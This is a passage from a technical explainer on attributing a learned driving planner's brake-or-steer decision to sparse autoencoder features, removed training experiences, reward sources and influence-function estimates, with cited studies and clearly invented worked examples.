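The estimate fails where a score has levelled off. Suppose a feature *f* measures free space, with a value of 2 in this scene and an average of 0, and the no-collision score is 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 3f)). The score in this scene is 0.98 and its slope is only 0.053, so the estimated effect is 2 × 0.053 ≈ 0.11. Actually setting the feature to 0 lowers the score to 0.12, an effect of 0.86. A feature like this could miss the shortlist even though it determines the score. This is most likely for emergency trajectories with a near-certain outcome.

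An investigator studying braking or steering must also keep the sign of each effect. The exact measure in *Driving the Wrong Way* averages absolute changes, so it shows how strongly a feature affects a score but not whether the feature raises or lowers it.

In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, but it counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight on. Motzkus and Bernhard also found that features for a car ahead affected every score in GTRS, including the one for obeying traffic lights. They think the planner learned this because cars often stop in front of others at red lights. If an investigator found such a feature behind an emergency stop, it would reflect a correlation in the training data that has little to do with stopping distance.

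They also found that removing the rear camera from iPad's input did not change the features at all. One of the edits suggested for the replay, adding a car close behind, would therefore be pointless for that planner if only the rear camera shows the car.

### What happened when features were suppressed

Motzkus and Bernhard then set three features of GTRS to zero. They chose one because it seemed to harm several scores, and the other two because they were closely related to the first. The table compares the NAVSIM benchmark scores of the trajectories the planner chose with and without these features.

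| Measure | With the features | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |

The planner became more cautious, colliding less often but making less progress. Its new trajectories tended to stay in the lane, so the change might favour braking in the running case, though the study did not examine emergencies separately.

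The autoencoder itself also changed the driving. GTRS scored 0.524 before its insertion, so the three features account for a larger gain over the 0.496 than over the original planner. Motzkus and Bernhard tried several dictionaries, and the overall score varied widely even though each one reconstructed the vectors well:

| Features | Active at once | Variance reconstructed | Overall driving score |
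|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The dictionary with 128 features reconstructed more of the variance than the one with 64, but the planner drove worse with it. The small part that a dictionary misses can evidently affect the scores a lot. The best and worst rows differ by 0.134, more than the gain of 0.096 from suppressing the three features. The score of 0.593 is still higher than any in this table, but the paper reports no comparison with suppressing three randomly chosen features.

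That comparison is important because removing almost any influential feature can change behaviour. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested features in robot policies by zeroing them while the robot worked, with randomly chosen active features as a control. In the part of one policy that produces the movements, zeroing the top-ranked features made the robot fail broadly. Zeroing features selected because they matched a particular event reduced success almost equally on the intended tasks and on others. A driving feature that shifts the margin might likewise be involved in all driving, rather than specifically in emergency braking.

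### Extending the method to a world-model driver

Researchers do not seem to have published a study of sparse features in a driving world model yet. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) lists causal explanations that relate to the car's actions as an open challenge. In the closest work, *Beyond Task Success* (2026), Mai, Zhu and Do trained sparse autoencoders on seven policies for robot arms, four of which had learned to predict the future as well as to act. They defined a feature as "predictive" if its activity related to later states or actions across many episodes, and used a classifier trained on a hand-checked sample to assign the labels. In the vectors for the current image, 2.7 to 17% of features were predictive in those four policies, compared with at most 1.2% in the other three. Mai and colleagues describe this evidence as associative, so it doesn't show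 that the policies used these features.

Still, some driving systems have an obvious place for an autoencoder. In one version of *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, the world model encodes five past camera frames into a latent state that a separate planner uses to choose a trajectory. An investigator could train the autoencoder on that latent state. In a driver like Think2Drive, the autoencoder would go between the latent state and the policy.

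If the planner also predicts futures, as WoTE does, a feature of the current scene can affect the scores directly or by changing those predictions. To separate the two effects, the investigator can first edit the feature but keep the original predicted futures, then restore the feature but use the futures predicted from the edited state. If the margin changes only in the second test, the feature acts through the world model.

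The designers could also make the latent state sparse from the start. *LpWM* (2026) does this for simple planning tasks, and its sparse versions did better than the corresponding dense world model at every prediction length tested. This design would avoid the reconstruction error of an autoencoder added later, but it can't help explain an incident in a car that already has a dense latent state.

### Ranking features in the running case

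Suppose a car with a learned driver like Think2Drive braked with a margin of +0.30. The investigator trains an autoencoder with 384 features, 24 of them active at once, on latent states from many drives, and applies it at the moment the car committed to braking.

The investigator should not simply replace the latent state with its reconstruction, because the reconstruction error could shift the margin before any feature has changed. It is better to add only the effect of the edit to the original state:

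x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

Here z is the original code and z′ is the edited code. Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place, so the margin remains exactly +0.30 when nothing is edited.

With only 24 active features, the investigator can skip the quick estimate and set each feature to its average in turn. The table shows three invented results.

| Feature set to its average | Change in braking score | Change in steering score | New margin |
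|---|---|---|---|
| Large object ahead | −0.50 | −0.45 | +0.25 |
| Queue of stopped cars | −0.35 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Open space on the left | 0.00 | −0.25 | +0.55 |

The object feature has the largest effect on the individual scores for braking and steering, but it hardly affects the choice because it raises both about equally. The queue feature ranks first for braking, since the car would swerve without it. The open-space feature pushes towards steering, but the features favouring braking outweigh it.

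The queue result stands out if changing random active features by the same amount moves the margin by no more than 0.04. The investigator should also turn up the 360 inactive features one at a time. A feature for an occupied left lane would be inactive in this scene, and its absence could be one reason the steering score was as high as it was.

The features' individual effects may not add up to the margin. Motzkus and Bernhard found several features for a car ahead that seemed to carry some of the same information. The investigator should therefore also test such features as a group, as with similar clips and objects.

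A second autoencoder, trained on the same latent states from different random starting weights, may divide them differently. It might have separate features for queues on motorways and queues at traffic lights, neither of which reverses the choice alone. Gagvani and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders with one random seed, so they can't show whether feature 137 would appear again. For the running case, the investigator could train five autoencoders, match their features by direction, and keep the queue explanation only if similar features, alone or together, lower the margin in most of them.

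### From a feature to training scenes

The name "queue of stopped cars" is a guess about what the feature responds to. To choose it, the investigator runs the recorded training scenes through the driver, sorts them by the feature's activation and looks at those at the top. The list should include only one frame per drive, because neighbouring frames from the same drive would otherwise fill it. The investigator might choose this name if, for example, 41 of the top 50 scenes show cars waiting in traffic.

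People can easily misjudge such a list. The 50 strongest scenes for a cluster in the study by Gagvani and colleagues are only 0.05% of the test set, whereas some individual features were active in over 40% of it. Scenes with moderate activation may show something different. Heatmaps of the image regions related to a feature can help, but Motzkus and Bernhard warn that a feature may represent lighting, weather or the layout of the whole scene, which a heatmap shows poorly. The investigator can test the name by adding a queue to an empty road and, separately, removing all but one stationary car from a queue. If the feature stays just as active for the single car, "stationary car" is a better name.

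Even when a feature is named correctly, the scenes listed for it resemble each other in the driver's latent state but did not necessarily cause the feature. The top scenes in the study by Gagvani and colleagues came from the test set, which the planner never trained on, so they could not have created its features even though they activated them strongly. The training set also needs filtering, because the team trained the autoencoders on all 415,663 of its scenes but the planner on only 250,000 of them.

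Restricting the list to scenes the driver trained on does not solve this problem. The feature may already have existed when a scene came up in training, in which case the scene activated it without changing the weights much. Scenes with low activation may have mattered more. For example, clips of moving traffic could have taught the network to distinguish moving traffic from a queue. A pretrained image encoder might also have made that distinction before it processed any driving data.

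The feature and its effect on braking can also come from different experience. The world model might have learned to represent queues from ordinary traffic logs, while the policy learned from penalties for simulated rear-end crashes to brake when the queue feature was active. Searching for the recorded scenes that activate the feature most strongly would find the queues but could miss the crashes. If the driver was trained in imagination, some of the strongest activations may also have occurred in imagined rollouts, which may not have been saved.

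The list is still useful because it reduces millions of frames to a specific hypothesis, that stopping behind queues in training made this driver more likely to brake for a lone obstacle. Researchers could estimate how much each training scene influenced the feature's activation to find the scenes that strengthened it. A more direct test is to retrain the driver without the queue scenes and measure whether the margin falls.

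## Removing training experience and replaying or repeating the training

The most direct way to find out whether some training experience contributed to a choice is to train the driver again without it and measure the brake-steer margin in the same scene. For a training set D and a group of examples G within it:

effect of G = margin after training on D − margin after training on D without G

If the margin is +0.30 with the group and −0.10 without it, the group contributed 0.40, and without it the car would have swerved. A negative effect means that the group moved the margin towards swerving. Most other methods of training data attribution are attempts to estimate this difference with less computation.

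Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, turn the definition into a search for the smallest set of trajectories (recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards) whose absence from the training data changes what the agent does in a given situation. They point out that this search is feasible only in very small problems. Even 60 trajectories have about 10¹⁸ subsets, and each subset would need its own training run.

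The smallest set also may not be unique. In the earlier example, 1,000 similar clips of hard stops each added 0.001 to a margin of +0.3, so removing any 301 of them would reverse the choice. Naming one such set as the cause would be arbitrary. Removing all the clips of one kind gives a more useful answer and takes only one training run for each kind.

### What it means to remove an experience

Suppose the driver once swerved during training, left the road and received a penalty. An investigator who still has the training log can replay the training without that record. The investigator can also keep the record and delete only the penalty, to see whether the penalty or the rest of the event mattered. A third option is to restart the training without the record and let the driver explore again.

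Letting the driver explore again during retraining can hide the effect of removing a single record. Without the first road departure, the new driver may leave the road a few hundred attempts later and learn the same thing. Replaying the fixed log without the record measures the record's role in the original training, so this method is suited to explaining a particular car's behavior. Exploring again is the better test of whether the next version would behave differently. The distinction doesn't apply to a driver that learned only from a fixed set of recorded drives, because it does no exploring.

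### Exact replay for a driver with a table of values

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) compared skipping records with deleting their penalties in the CARLA simulator. The driver looks up its situation in a table that holds one value for each combination of situation and action, and takes the action with the highest value. It has no neural network or world model. Seven coarse features describe the situation, including speed, position in the lane, and the type and distance of any object. Every 0.2 seconds the driver chooses one of nine actions, each combining left, straight or right steering with throttle, coasting or braking.

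During training, each step changes one entry in the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the value of action *a* in situation *s*, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is 0.98. If the drive ends at this step, the term with γ drops out. The step size α is n^(−0.6), where n is the number of times the driver has updated Q(s, a). A penalty of 100 therefore lowers Q(s, a) by 66 on the second update but by only 6.3 on the hundredth, so the influence of a crash depends partly on when it happened.

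The reward is the progress in metres minus 0.1 per decision, with a bonus of 50 for reaching the goal. Leaving the road costs 100 and ends the drive. Minor events, such as touching the edge of the lane or failing to yield to a pedestrian, cost 1. Irfan and colleagues call every logged step with such an event a bad experience. They then replayed the log from the same starting table in three ways:

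- FULL applies every update and reproduces the trained table exactly.
- SKIP leaves out the updates from bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE applies those updates without the penalty for the event. A drive that ended at that point still ends there.

The driver learned in six stages, each starting from the table learned in the previous stage. The last stage is a 232 m loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The results table shows how many of 40 new starting positions led to the goal when the bad experiences from that stage were left intact, skipped or neutralised.

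| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

When training on the full task was repeated without the bad experiences or without their penalties, the driver never reached the goal. But in half of the stages, removing them made almost no difference. The full-task result covers only the last 1,200 episodes of that stage, in which bad experiences made up 75,614 of 344,627 updates. Irfan and colleagues did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison, so the driver may have failed partly because it had fewer updates to learn from.

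In the loop and pedestrian stages, deleting the penalties did more damage than deleting the experiences, because a record without its penalty stays in the log as an example of good progress. A car that drives towards a pedestrian at 5 m/s covers 1 m per decision and earns 0.9, which the penalty of 1 turns into −0.1. Without the penalty, the driver learns to keep going. At one starting position, the FULL driver stops for the pedestrian, while the NEUTRALIZE driver hits them.

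Skipping has its own side effect, which is easiest to see in CliffWalking, a small test problem. If training skips the falls, the value of stepping off the cliff stays at its initial 0, compared with −109 in the trained table. The agent then walks off the cliff repeatedly, because the untried action has a higher value than actions whose learned values are negative. A neural network has no blank entries, so after a removal it estimates the missing case from whatever it learned in similar cases.

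### The road departure in episode 435

Irfan and colleagues also explained single decisions. They took drives in which the FULL driver reached the goal but the SKIP or NEUTRALIZE driver failed, and traced each failure back to the last decision that FULL would have made differently. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal or neutralisation would change FULL's choice.

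In their main example, the driver chose to steer left and brake (A) rather than go straight with throttle (B). The group they found contains one event. In training episode 435, the driver went straight with throttle in the same situation and left the road, which lowered the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53. The margin here is Q(A) − Q(B):

| Replay | Margin | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| With the event | +6.14 | Left and brake |
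| With the event but without its penalty | +0.48 | Left and brake |
| Without the event | −1.49 | Straight and throttle |

The event moved the margin by 6.14 − (−1.49) = 7.63. Its penalty accounts for 6.14 − 0.48 = 5.66, about three quarters. The remaining 1.97 comes from the rest of the record, mainly that the drive ended there, so the action led to no further progress. This remainder was just enough on its own to keep the driver braking, so the penalty does not fully explain the choice, although it had the larger effect.

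The search covered 47 distinct decisions. For each one, it found a group of training events whose removal changed the driver's choice. In 46 of them, the driver switched to the named alternative, B, rather than to a third action. Removing a single event was enough in 25 cases. In 29 of the 46, the group consisted of earlier failed attempts at B in the same situation. In another 15, the events came from the situation that B leads to.

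As a check, the team removed the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere in the log, and the choice never changed. That is reassuring but unsurprising, since most updates in a table affect other entries. In a more demanding check, the team removed ordinary, unpenalised experiences of B in the same situation. This changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions that had such experiences, so some of these decisions depended on uneventful driving as well as on crashes.

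The team then tested whether the explained decisions affected whether the car reached the goal. They let the failing driver continue up to the decision and then handed control to the FULL driver, which reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid cases. With the explaining experiences removed, the driver failed in all 9. In the six cases where the FULL driver failed, it took over one to four steps before the car left the road, too late to recover. Most of these decisions therefore came too late to change the outcome, even though the team could identify the experiences behind them.

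### How far the result carries over

Many of the driver's choices were close. On the full task, the values of the two best actions typically differed by only 0.009, and a small edit can reverse a choice that close. This may partly explain why the groups were so small. In five of the 47 decisions, the driver chose an action whose value it had never updated in that situation, and four were exact ties broken by a fixed order of actions.

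The seven features also put physically different situations into the same entry. A crash at one junction can therefore count against an action at another, and a developer who looks at the recording may not see the resemblance. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so nobody knows whether another run would attribute its choices to similar events. The explained situations lie on the failing driver's path, and the FULL driver had passed through the explained situation in only 38 of 140 cases that the team examined.

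Exact replay is difficult for a neural network because every example changes the same weights. Irfan and colleagues conclude that their exact replay works only for a table, and that networks will need approximate estimates. An engineer could still leave one clip out and repeat a network's training from the same starting weights, but each repeat takes as much computation as the original training. Parallel arithmetic on graphics processors may also give slightly different results each time, and these differences can grow over millions of steps. If leaving out one clip moves the margin by 0.001, they can easily hide the change.

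Separating the event from its penalty should carry over better. In a driver like Think2Drive, the world model learns to predict rewards and the ends of drives separately, so an investigator can change the recorded rewards and leave the endings alone. None of the four terms in Think2Drive's reward separately penalises crashes. If nothing else in the training does either, the driver has to learn to avoid crashes from the loss of future reward and from the speed term, which depends on the distance to other objects. Neutralising a crash penalty would then change nothing. *D'BEAST* includes a small example of this, in which an agent crosses a frozen lake and falling into a hole ends the episode with a reward of 0. Neutralising the falls left the agent unchanged, while skipping them lowered its success rate from 11.0% to 7.5%.

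### Retraining without clusters of trajectories

Deshmukh and colleagues had already applied removal to neural networks in 2023. Their agents learned from fixed recordings, so exploration was not a concern. To avoid testing every subset, Deshmukh and colleagues grouped similar trajectories and removed one group at a time:

1. A sequence network turns each trajectory into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar vectors and chooses the number of groups.
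3. The vectors in a dataset are combined into one summary vector. The team computes it for the full data and for the data without each cluster.
4. For each cluster, they train a new policy without it, keeping the starting weights and all settings the same.
5. For the decision in question, they keep the policies whose action differs most from the original one. Among these, they pick the policy whose dataset summary changed least, and attribute the decision to the cluster it lacked.

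In a small grid world with 60 trajectories grouped into 10 clusters, removing a cluster changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of situations. Some of the trajectories that influenced a decision never came near the square where the agent made it. This supports the point that an investigator can't find the relevant training clips just by searching for scenes like the incident.

The results for Seaquest, a submarine video game, are harder to interpret. The new policy chose a different action in 90% to 94% of situations, whichever of the eight clusters the team removed. The game has 18 actions, so two policies that picked at random would differ in about 94% of situations. A policy retrained on all the data with another seed might have differed almost as much, but the published comparison doesn't include one. If removing almost any cluster changes almost every action, we can learn little about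 a cluster from the actions that change when it is removed.

Two of the eight clusters received 57% of the attributions in Seaquest. Removing these two also changed the dataset summary least, which suggests that the last step of the method strongly influenced which clusters were selected. According to the paper's text, the original policy's estimated return matched or exceeded that of every retrained policy, but in its table the return rose from 86.0 to 87.3 when one of these clusters was removed and to 89.2 when the other was. Experiences in these clusters could still have influenced the agent's choices without improving its performance.

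*"Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories": A Reproducibility Study* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024) found partial support for the original paper's claims that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated return, that the trajectories in a cluster share a recognisable pattern, and that distant trajectories can influence a decision. It could not support the claim that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision. The original evidence for that claim came from 10 participants, who chose the attributed trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time. A second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (Feng, Bot and colleagues, 2024), was more favourable to the method, but participants in its larger human study found the explanations harder to interpret in complex environments.

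The method also attributes each decision to exactly one cluster. In the running case, removing either the hard stops or the stops behind queues might reverse the choice. The method would select the cluster whose removal changed the dataset summary less. An investigator would do better to report the margin after each removal, including removals that did not reverse the choice.

### Shorter segments of behaviour

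A whole drive contains many behaviours, and one with a single emergency stop may consist mostly of waiting at lights. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore cuts recordings into shorter pieces automatically. A network converts sequences of states and actions into codes from a small dictionary, and a clustering step then groups codes that often follow each other or have similar vectors. In the game Seaquest this produced ten groups, including "filling oxygen", "moving left" and three that the researchers could describe only as varied exploration.

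They do not remove anything, however. For each behaviour they train a separate policy to imitate its segments, and they attribute an action to the behaviour whose imitator best matches the main policy. For discrete actions, the best match is the one with the lowest cross-entropy:

mismatch = −Σ p(action) ln p_k(action)

where p is the main policy's probability and p_k is that of the imitator for behaviour *k*. Suppose the driver in the running case brakes with a probability of 0.6 and steers with 0.4. An imitator of queue stops gives 0.9 and 0.1, and an imitator of lane changes gives 0.3 and 0.7. The mismatch is 0.98 for the queue stops and 0.87 for the lane changes. The method would attribute the decision to lane changes, even though the car most probably brakes.

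As with the scenes that activate a feature, even a close match would not show that the driver learned to brake from queue stops. The segments are still a good starting point for a removal test because they separate an emergency stop from the minutes of ordinary driving around it.

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) combined short segments with retraining, using simulated robots with two competing goals, such as speed and saving energy. When both goals had equal weight, one cluster of segments for a running robot consisted of short, slow hops. A policy trained without that cluster scored 34% higher on speed and 15% lower on saving energy. (The paper's discussion reverses these directions, but its table and its description of the movements agree with each other.) For a four-legged robot, removing one cluster lowered both scores by about 13%. The cluster may have helped with both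 goals, or the remaining data may just have been poorer.

If removing some training experience lowers the driver's braking score and raises its steering score, that experience probably mattered for the choice between braking and steering. If both scores fall, the driver may simply have become worse overall.

*TREX* can't trace a behaviour to its origin in training, though, because it removes segments that the finished policy generated and trains smaller copies on the rest. It shows which behaviours a copy needs to reproduce the policy's priorities. The copies also differ from the original policy. In the running robot example, the copy trained on all segments scored 1,781 for speed, compared with 1,975 for the original.

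### Explanations by source of reward

Instead of asking which drives mattered, an investigator can ask which reward or penalty did. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra network for each source of reward while the agent itself is learning. Each of these influence predictors learns from only one source:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

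Here r_c is the reward from source *c*, such as a dangerous object. The predictor uses the reward's absolute value, so U_c measures how strongly the source affects a situation, whether it attracts or repels the agent. To explain a choice, the method simulates what follows the agent's action and the alternative, then compares each source's average influence along the two paths. In the running example, this comparison might show that the left lane is more strongly associated with penalties for leaving the lane centre.

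The team tested how well the predictors reflect the agent. In a small grid world, adding up the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones predicted the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time when at least one influence was strong. In a study with 81 people, 86% of those who received these explanations correctly predicted both of the agent's next two choices, compared with 55% of those who received none. The advantage over two other kinds of explanation was not statistically significant.

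The maximum in the formula causes a problem for driving because it assumes that, after the first action, the agent collects as much of that reward or penalty as it can. The predictor for lane penalties would therefore count lane departures after braking that the real driver would never make. An engineer can avoid this by using the driver's own next action instead of the maximum, and by keeping the sign of the reward. The parts then add up to the total difference in value between the two manoeuvres. If the lane penalty contributes +0.5 in favour of braking, the steering penalty +0.2 and the loss of progress −0.6, the total favours braking by 0.1. Without the lane penalty, it would favour swerving by 0.4.

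Influence predictors have to run during training, or at least on a complete log of it, so they are of little use after an incident if nobody planned for them. They don't identify any particular experience, but an investigator can use them to choose which penalty to neutralise first.

### A removal test for the running case

Suppose again that a driver like Think2Drive braked with a margin of +0.30, and that a feature for queues of stopped cars seemed to favour braking. The investigator sorts the training clips into groups by fixed rules before looking at any results. Hard braking could mean a deceleration above 5 m/s², a swerve could mean leaving the lane with a sideways acceleration above 3 m/s², and a near miss could mean coming within a second of a collision. Stops behind queues need their own group because the feature concerns them. Much of the rest is ordinary following. A hard stop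 can also be a near miss, so the investigator also needs a rule for clips that fit two groups.

The groups differ greatly in size. If ordinary following makes up 60% of the data and is removed without changing the number of training steps, the driver sees every remaining clip two and a half times as often. A change in the margin could then come from seeing hard stops more often instead of from losing the following clips. One remedy is to remove only as many following clips as there are hard stops. The investigator should also remove a random sample of the same size for comparison. *D'BEAST* lacked this comparison for the full task.

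The results in the table are invented. Each margin is an average over several training runs. The average with nothing removed is +0.28, close to the margin of the car in the incident.

| Removed from training | Change in braking score | Change in steering score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | +0.28 |
| Random clips | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Hard braking | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.22 |
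| Near misses | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| Hard braking and near misses | −0.22 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Swerves | −0.01 | −0.18 | +0.45 |
| Stops behind queues | −0.28 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| All ordinary following | −1.10 | −1.05 | +0.23 |

The choice reverses only when the queue stops are removed, which supports the hypothesis from the sparse features. The swerves favoured steering, as expected. Removing hard braking or near misses alone has a small effect (0.06 and 0.08 respectively), but removing both lowers the margin by 0.26. Each group evidently makes up for the loss of the other, so removing only one at a time would underestimate both effects. In the last row, both scores collapse. That driver has probably lost the ability to drive in traffic, so its margin is weak evidence about the original car.

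The investigator should repeat the measurement across the earlier grid of speeds, gaps and levels of grip. If removing the queue stops lowers the margin by a similar amount everywhere, the driver learned a general tendency to brake from them. If the margin falls only when the obstacle looks like the back of a car, their effect is narrower.

A group of experiences can still affect the policy if the investigator removes it from only part of the training. If the investigator deletes the swerves from the policy's training but keeps a world model that learned from them, the policy can still practise swerving in imagined rollouts. Swerves can also affect the policy when a new world model is trained without them, if the policy's rollouts still start from recorded swerves. The investigator can therefore compare three removals of the queue stops: from the world model's training only, from the starting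 points of the rollouts only, and from both. If the margin falls only when the world model is trained without them, the queue stops affected the choice through what the world model learned, for instance how to represent a row of stationary cars. Removing the influence of experience used to pretrain an image encoder requires retraining the encoder as well.

The stage of training matters for a similar reason. Irfan and colleagues edited only the latest stage and kept the table from the earlier ones, so the driver retained what it had already learned. Restarting a neural driver from a saved checkpoint has the same limitation, though it takes much less computation than training from scratch. Think2Drive has a reset halfway through training, so a test could treat the two halves separately. Removing pre-reset experience from the world model and the stored records, and post-reset experience from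 everything, would show which half mattered.

If the driver explores again during retraining, deleting the old clips is not enough, because the driver will produce new hard stops and near misses. Removing the situations that lead to them is more practical. Each kind of difficult event accounts for 40 of Think2Drive's 1,600 training routes, so dropping one kind removes 2.5% of them. This tests the effect of practising that kind of emergency, and an engineer could make the same change in the next version.

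Each additional group adds training time. If a complete training run takes three days on one graphics processor, the eight rows of the table take 24 days with one run each, but the averages need several runs per row. The number needed depends on how much the margin varies between runs. Testing every combination of four groups would take 16 runs, or 48 days. This is feasible for a research driver in a simulator, but hardly for a commercial one trained on thousands of processors. A smaller copy of the driver would take less computation, but as in *TREX*, the result would explain the copy rather than the original driver. The remaining option is to use the gradients from the original training to estimate the effect of removing experience, as *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) does for agents that learn while they explore.

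## Estimating the influence of training scenes without retraining

An influence function estimates how the brake-steer margin would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. It uses the trained driver's gradients, so an investigator can score every clip in the training set without retraining the driver. The result is an approximation, unlike the exact replay that Irfan and colleagues ran for a driver with a table of values.

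### The effect of one scene on the margin

Suppose training found the weights *w* that minimise L, the average loss over all training examples. The investigator now gives one example *z* a small extra weight ε, so that training would minimise L + ε ℓ(z), where ℓ(z) is the loss on that example. The effect on the margin *m* follows in four steps:

1. At the new minimum the gradients cancel: ∇L + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0.
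2. Raising ε slightly from zero adds a little of ∇ℓ(z) to this sum, so the weights have to move until ∇L has changed by the opposite amount. The curvature H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, converts a movement of the weights into a change of ∇L. Therefore H · dw/dε = −∇ℓ(z).
3. Solving for the movement gives dw/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).
4. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the margin gives the influence:

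I(z) = −∇m · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

An example with positive influence pushes the driver towards braking, and one with negative influence pushes it towards steering. Studies usually use the loss on a test example as *m*, but *IF-CPS* (Li, Li et al., 2026) notes that the formula works for any differentiable quantity. For a driver like Think2Drive, ∇m is the gradient of the best braking command's log-probability minus the best steering command's. If two braking commands are nearly tied, a small change in the weights could swap them, and the formula would miss the swap.

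A driver with two weights is enough to show the effect of the curvature. Let H = diag(2, 0.5), so that H⁻¹ = diag(0.5, 2), and let ∇m = (1, 1).

| Example | Loss gradient | H⁻¹ × gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.4, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | 0.2 |
| B | (0, −0.2) | (0, −0.4) | 0.4 |

Example B has half the gradient of example A but twice the influence. The loss curves only weakly along the second weight, so changing that weight barely raises the loss on the rest of the training data. Weights that matter mainly in emergencies probably also have low curvature, because few clips constrain them. A method that ignored curvature would score A at 0.4 and B at 0.2, ranking them in the wrong order.

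Weak curvature also magnifies every error, because the calculation divides by a number near zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to each diagonal entry of H. In the example, a damping of 1 gives A and B the same influence, 0.13, and any larger value puts A ahead. An investigator should therefore check that the most influential clip still ranks first when the damping changes.

### From one scene to a group

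Each of *n* training examples has a weight of 1/n in the average loss. Removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n, so for a group of examples G:

change in margin ≈ −(1/n) × sum of I(z) over G

If 100 of 1,000 training examples each have an influence of 0.3, removing them changes the margin by about −(100 × 0.3) / 1,000 = −0.03. If the car in the running case braked with a margin of +0.30, it would still brake, with a margin of about +0.27.

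The formula assumes that the removed examples are a tiny fraction of the data, and a tenth is larger than that. When all examples have the same curvature and the margin depends linearly on the weights, the exact change is the estimate multiplied by n / (n − k), where *n* is the number of training examples and *k* is the number removed. For 100 removed examples, the exact change is −0.033 and the estimate is −0.03, a difference that hardly matters. For 500, the exact change is −0.30, twice the estimate of −0.15.

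The influences of all training examples also add up to zero, because their gradients cancel at the minimum. If 100 of 1,000 examples each have an influence of 0.3, the other 900 must average −0.033. An influence therefore measures a clip's effect relative to the average clip, not its share of the margin, so it would be a mistake to report that a clip "accounts for 5% of the braking".

All of this assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss. Engineers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches one, and the curvature may be zero or negative in some directions, which is another reason for damping.

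### Making the gradients small enough to store

For a driver with 10 million weights, H has 10¹⁴ entries and would fill 400 terabytes at four bytes each, so nobody computes it in full. Because one incident has one margin, the investigator can solve for the vector u = H⁻¹∇m once, without computing H⁻¹ itself, and then compute −u · ∇ℓ(z) for every clip.

One way to find such a vector is to improve a guess in steps, each of which needs only the product of H and a vector. *IF-CPS* uses five steps, which is often too few for weakly curved directions. For example, if the largest curvature is 2 and another direction has a curvature of 0.05, the true inverse in that direction is 20, but five steps starting from zero reach only about 2.4.

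Random projection shortens the gradients instead. The investigator multiplies every gradient by a matrix R of random numbers, which has one row per weight and, say, 2,048 columns. This reduces a gradient of 10 million numbers to one of 2,048. If the random numbers are suitably scaled, the dot product of two projected gradients equals the original dot product on average. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the typical error is 1/√2,048, or about 0.02. The investigator must use the same R for every clip and for the margin. For 200,000 clips, the projected gradients take up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 8 terabytes for the originals.

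Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, measured how closely a ranking of training clips based on projected gradients matched the ranking from full gradients, using a video generator with 1.3 billion weights. The rank correlation was 0.47 with 128 dimensions, 0.75 with 512 and 0.76 with 2,048. Projection alone therefore changes the ranking noticeably, and storing more than 512 dimensions barely improved the match.

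### What driving planners learn from a demonstration

The most relevant use of these tools in driving is in *PAD* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The team wanted to know which of 208,413 synthetic demonstrations were worth adding to the real data used to train three planners. Each planner turns camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a driving command into a four-second trajectory. DiffusionDrive refines 20 rough trajectories by removing noise, LTF predicts one trajectory directly, and MeanFuser combines eight proposals. None of them has a world model.

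Their estimator works as follows:

1. Train the planner on real data only and run it on 4,000 real scenes held back for calibration.
2. Score each of these scenes with EPDMS, an overall driving score that covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and other criteria. Convert each score to A, its distance from the average in standard deviations.
3. Compute the gradient of the planner's trajectory loss for every calibration scene and every candidate, and project it to 2,048 numbers.
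4. Estimate how much each candidate would reduce the loss on each calibration scene. In place of H, the team used the average product of projected gradients from a few thousand real scenes, with damping.
5. Multiply each of these reductions by the scene's A and add up the results.

Steps 2 and 5 make a demonstration's value depend on how well the planner drives, but in a way that would mislead an investigator. A is negative for scenes that the planner handled badly. If the planner scored two standard deviations below average in an emergency, a demonstration that would reduce its error there by 0.5 receives −2 × 0.5 = −1 for that scene. The method therefore ranks demonstrations higher when they resemble what the planner already does well, and a clip that would teach it a better emergency stop can rank near the bottom.

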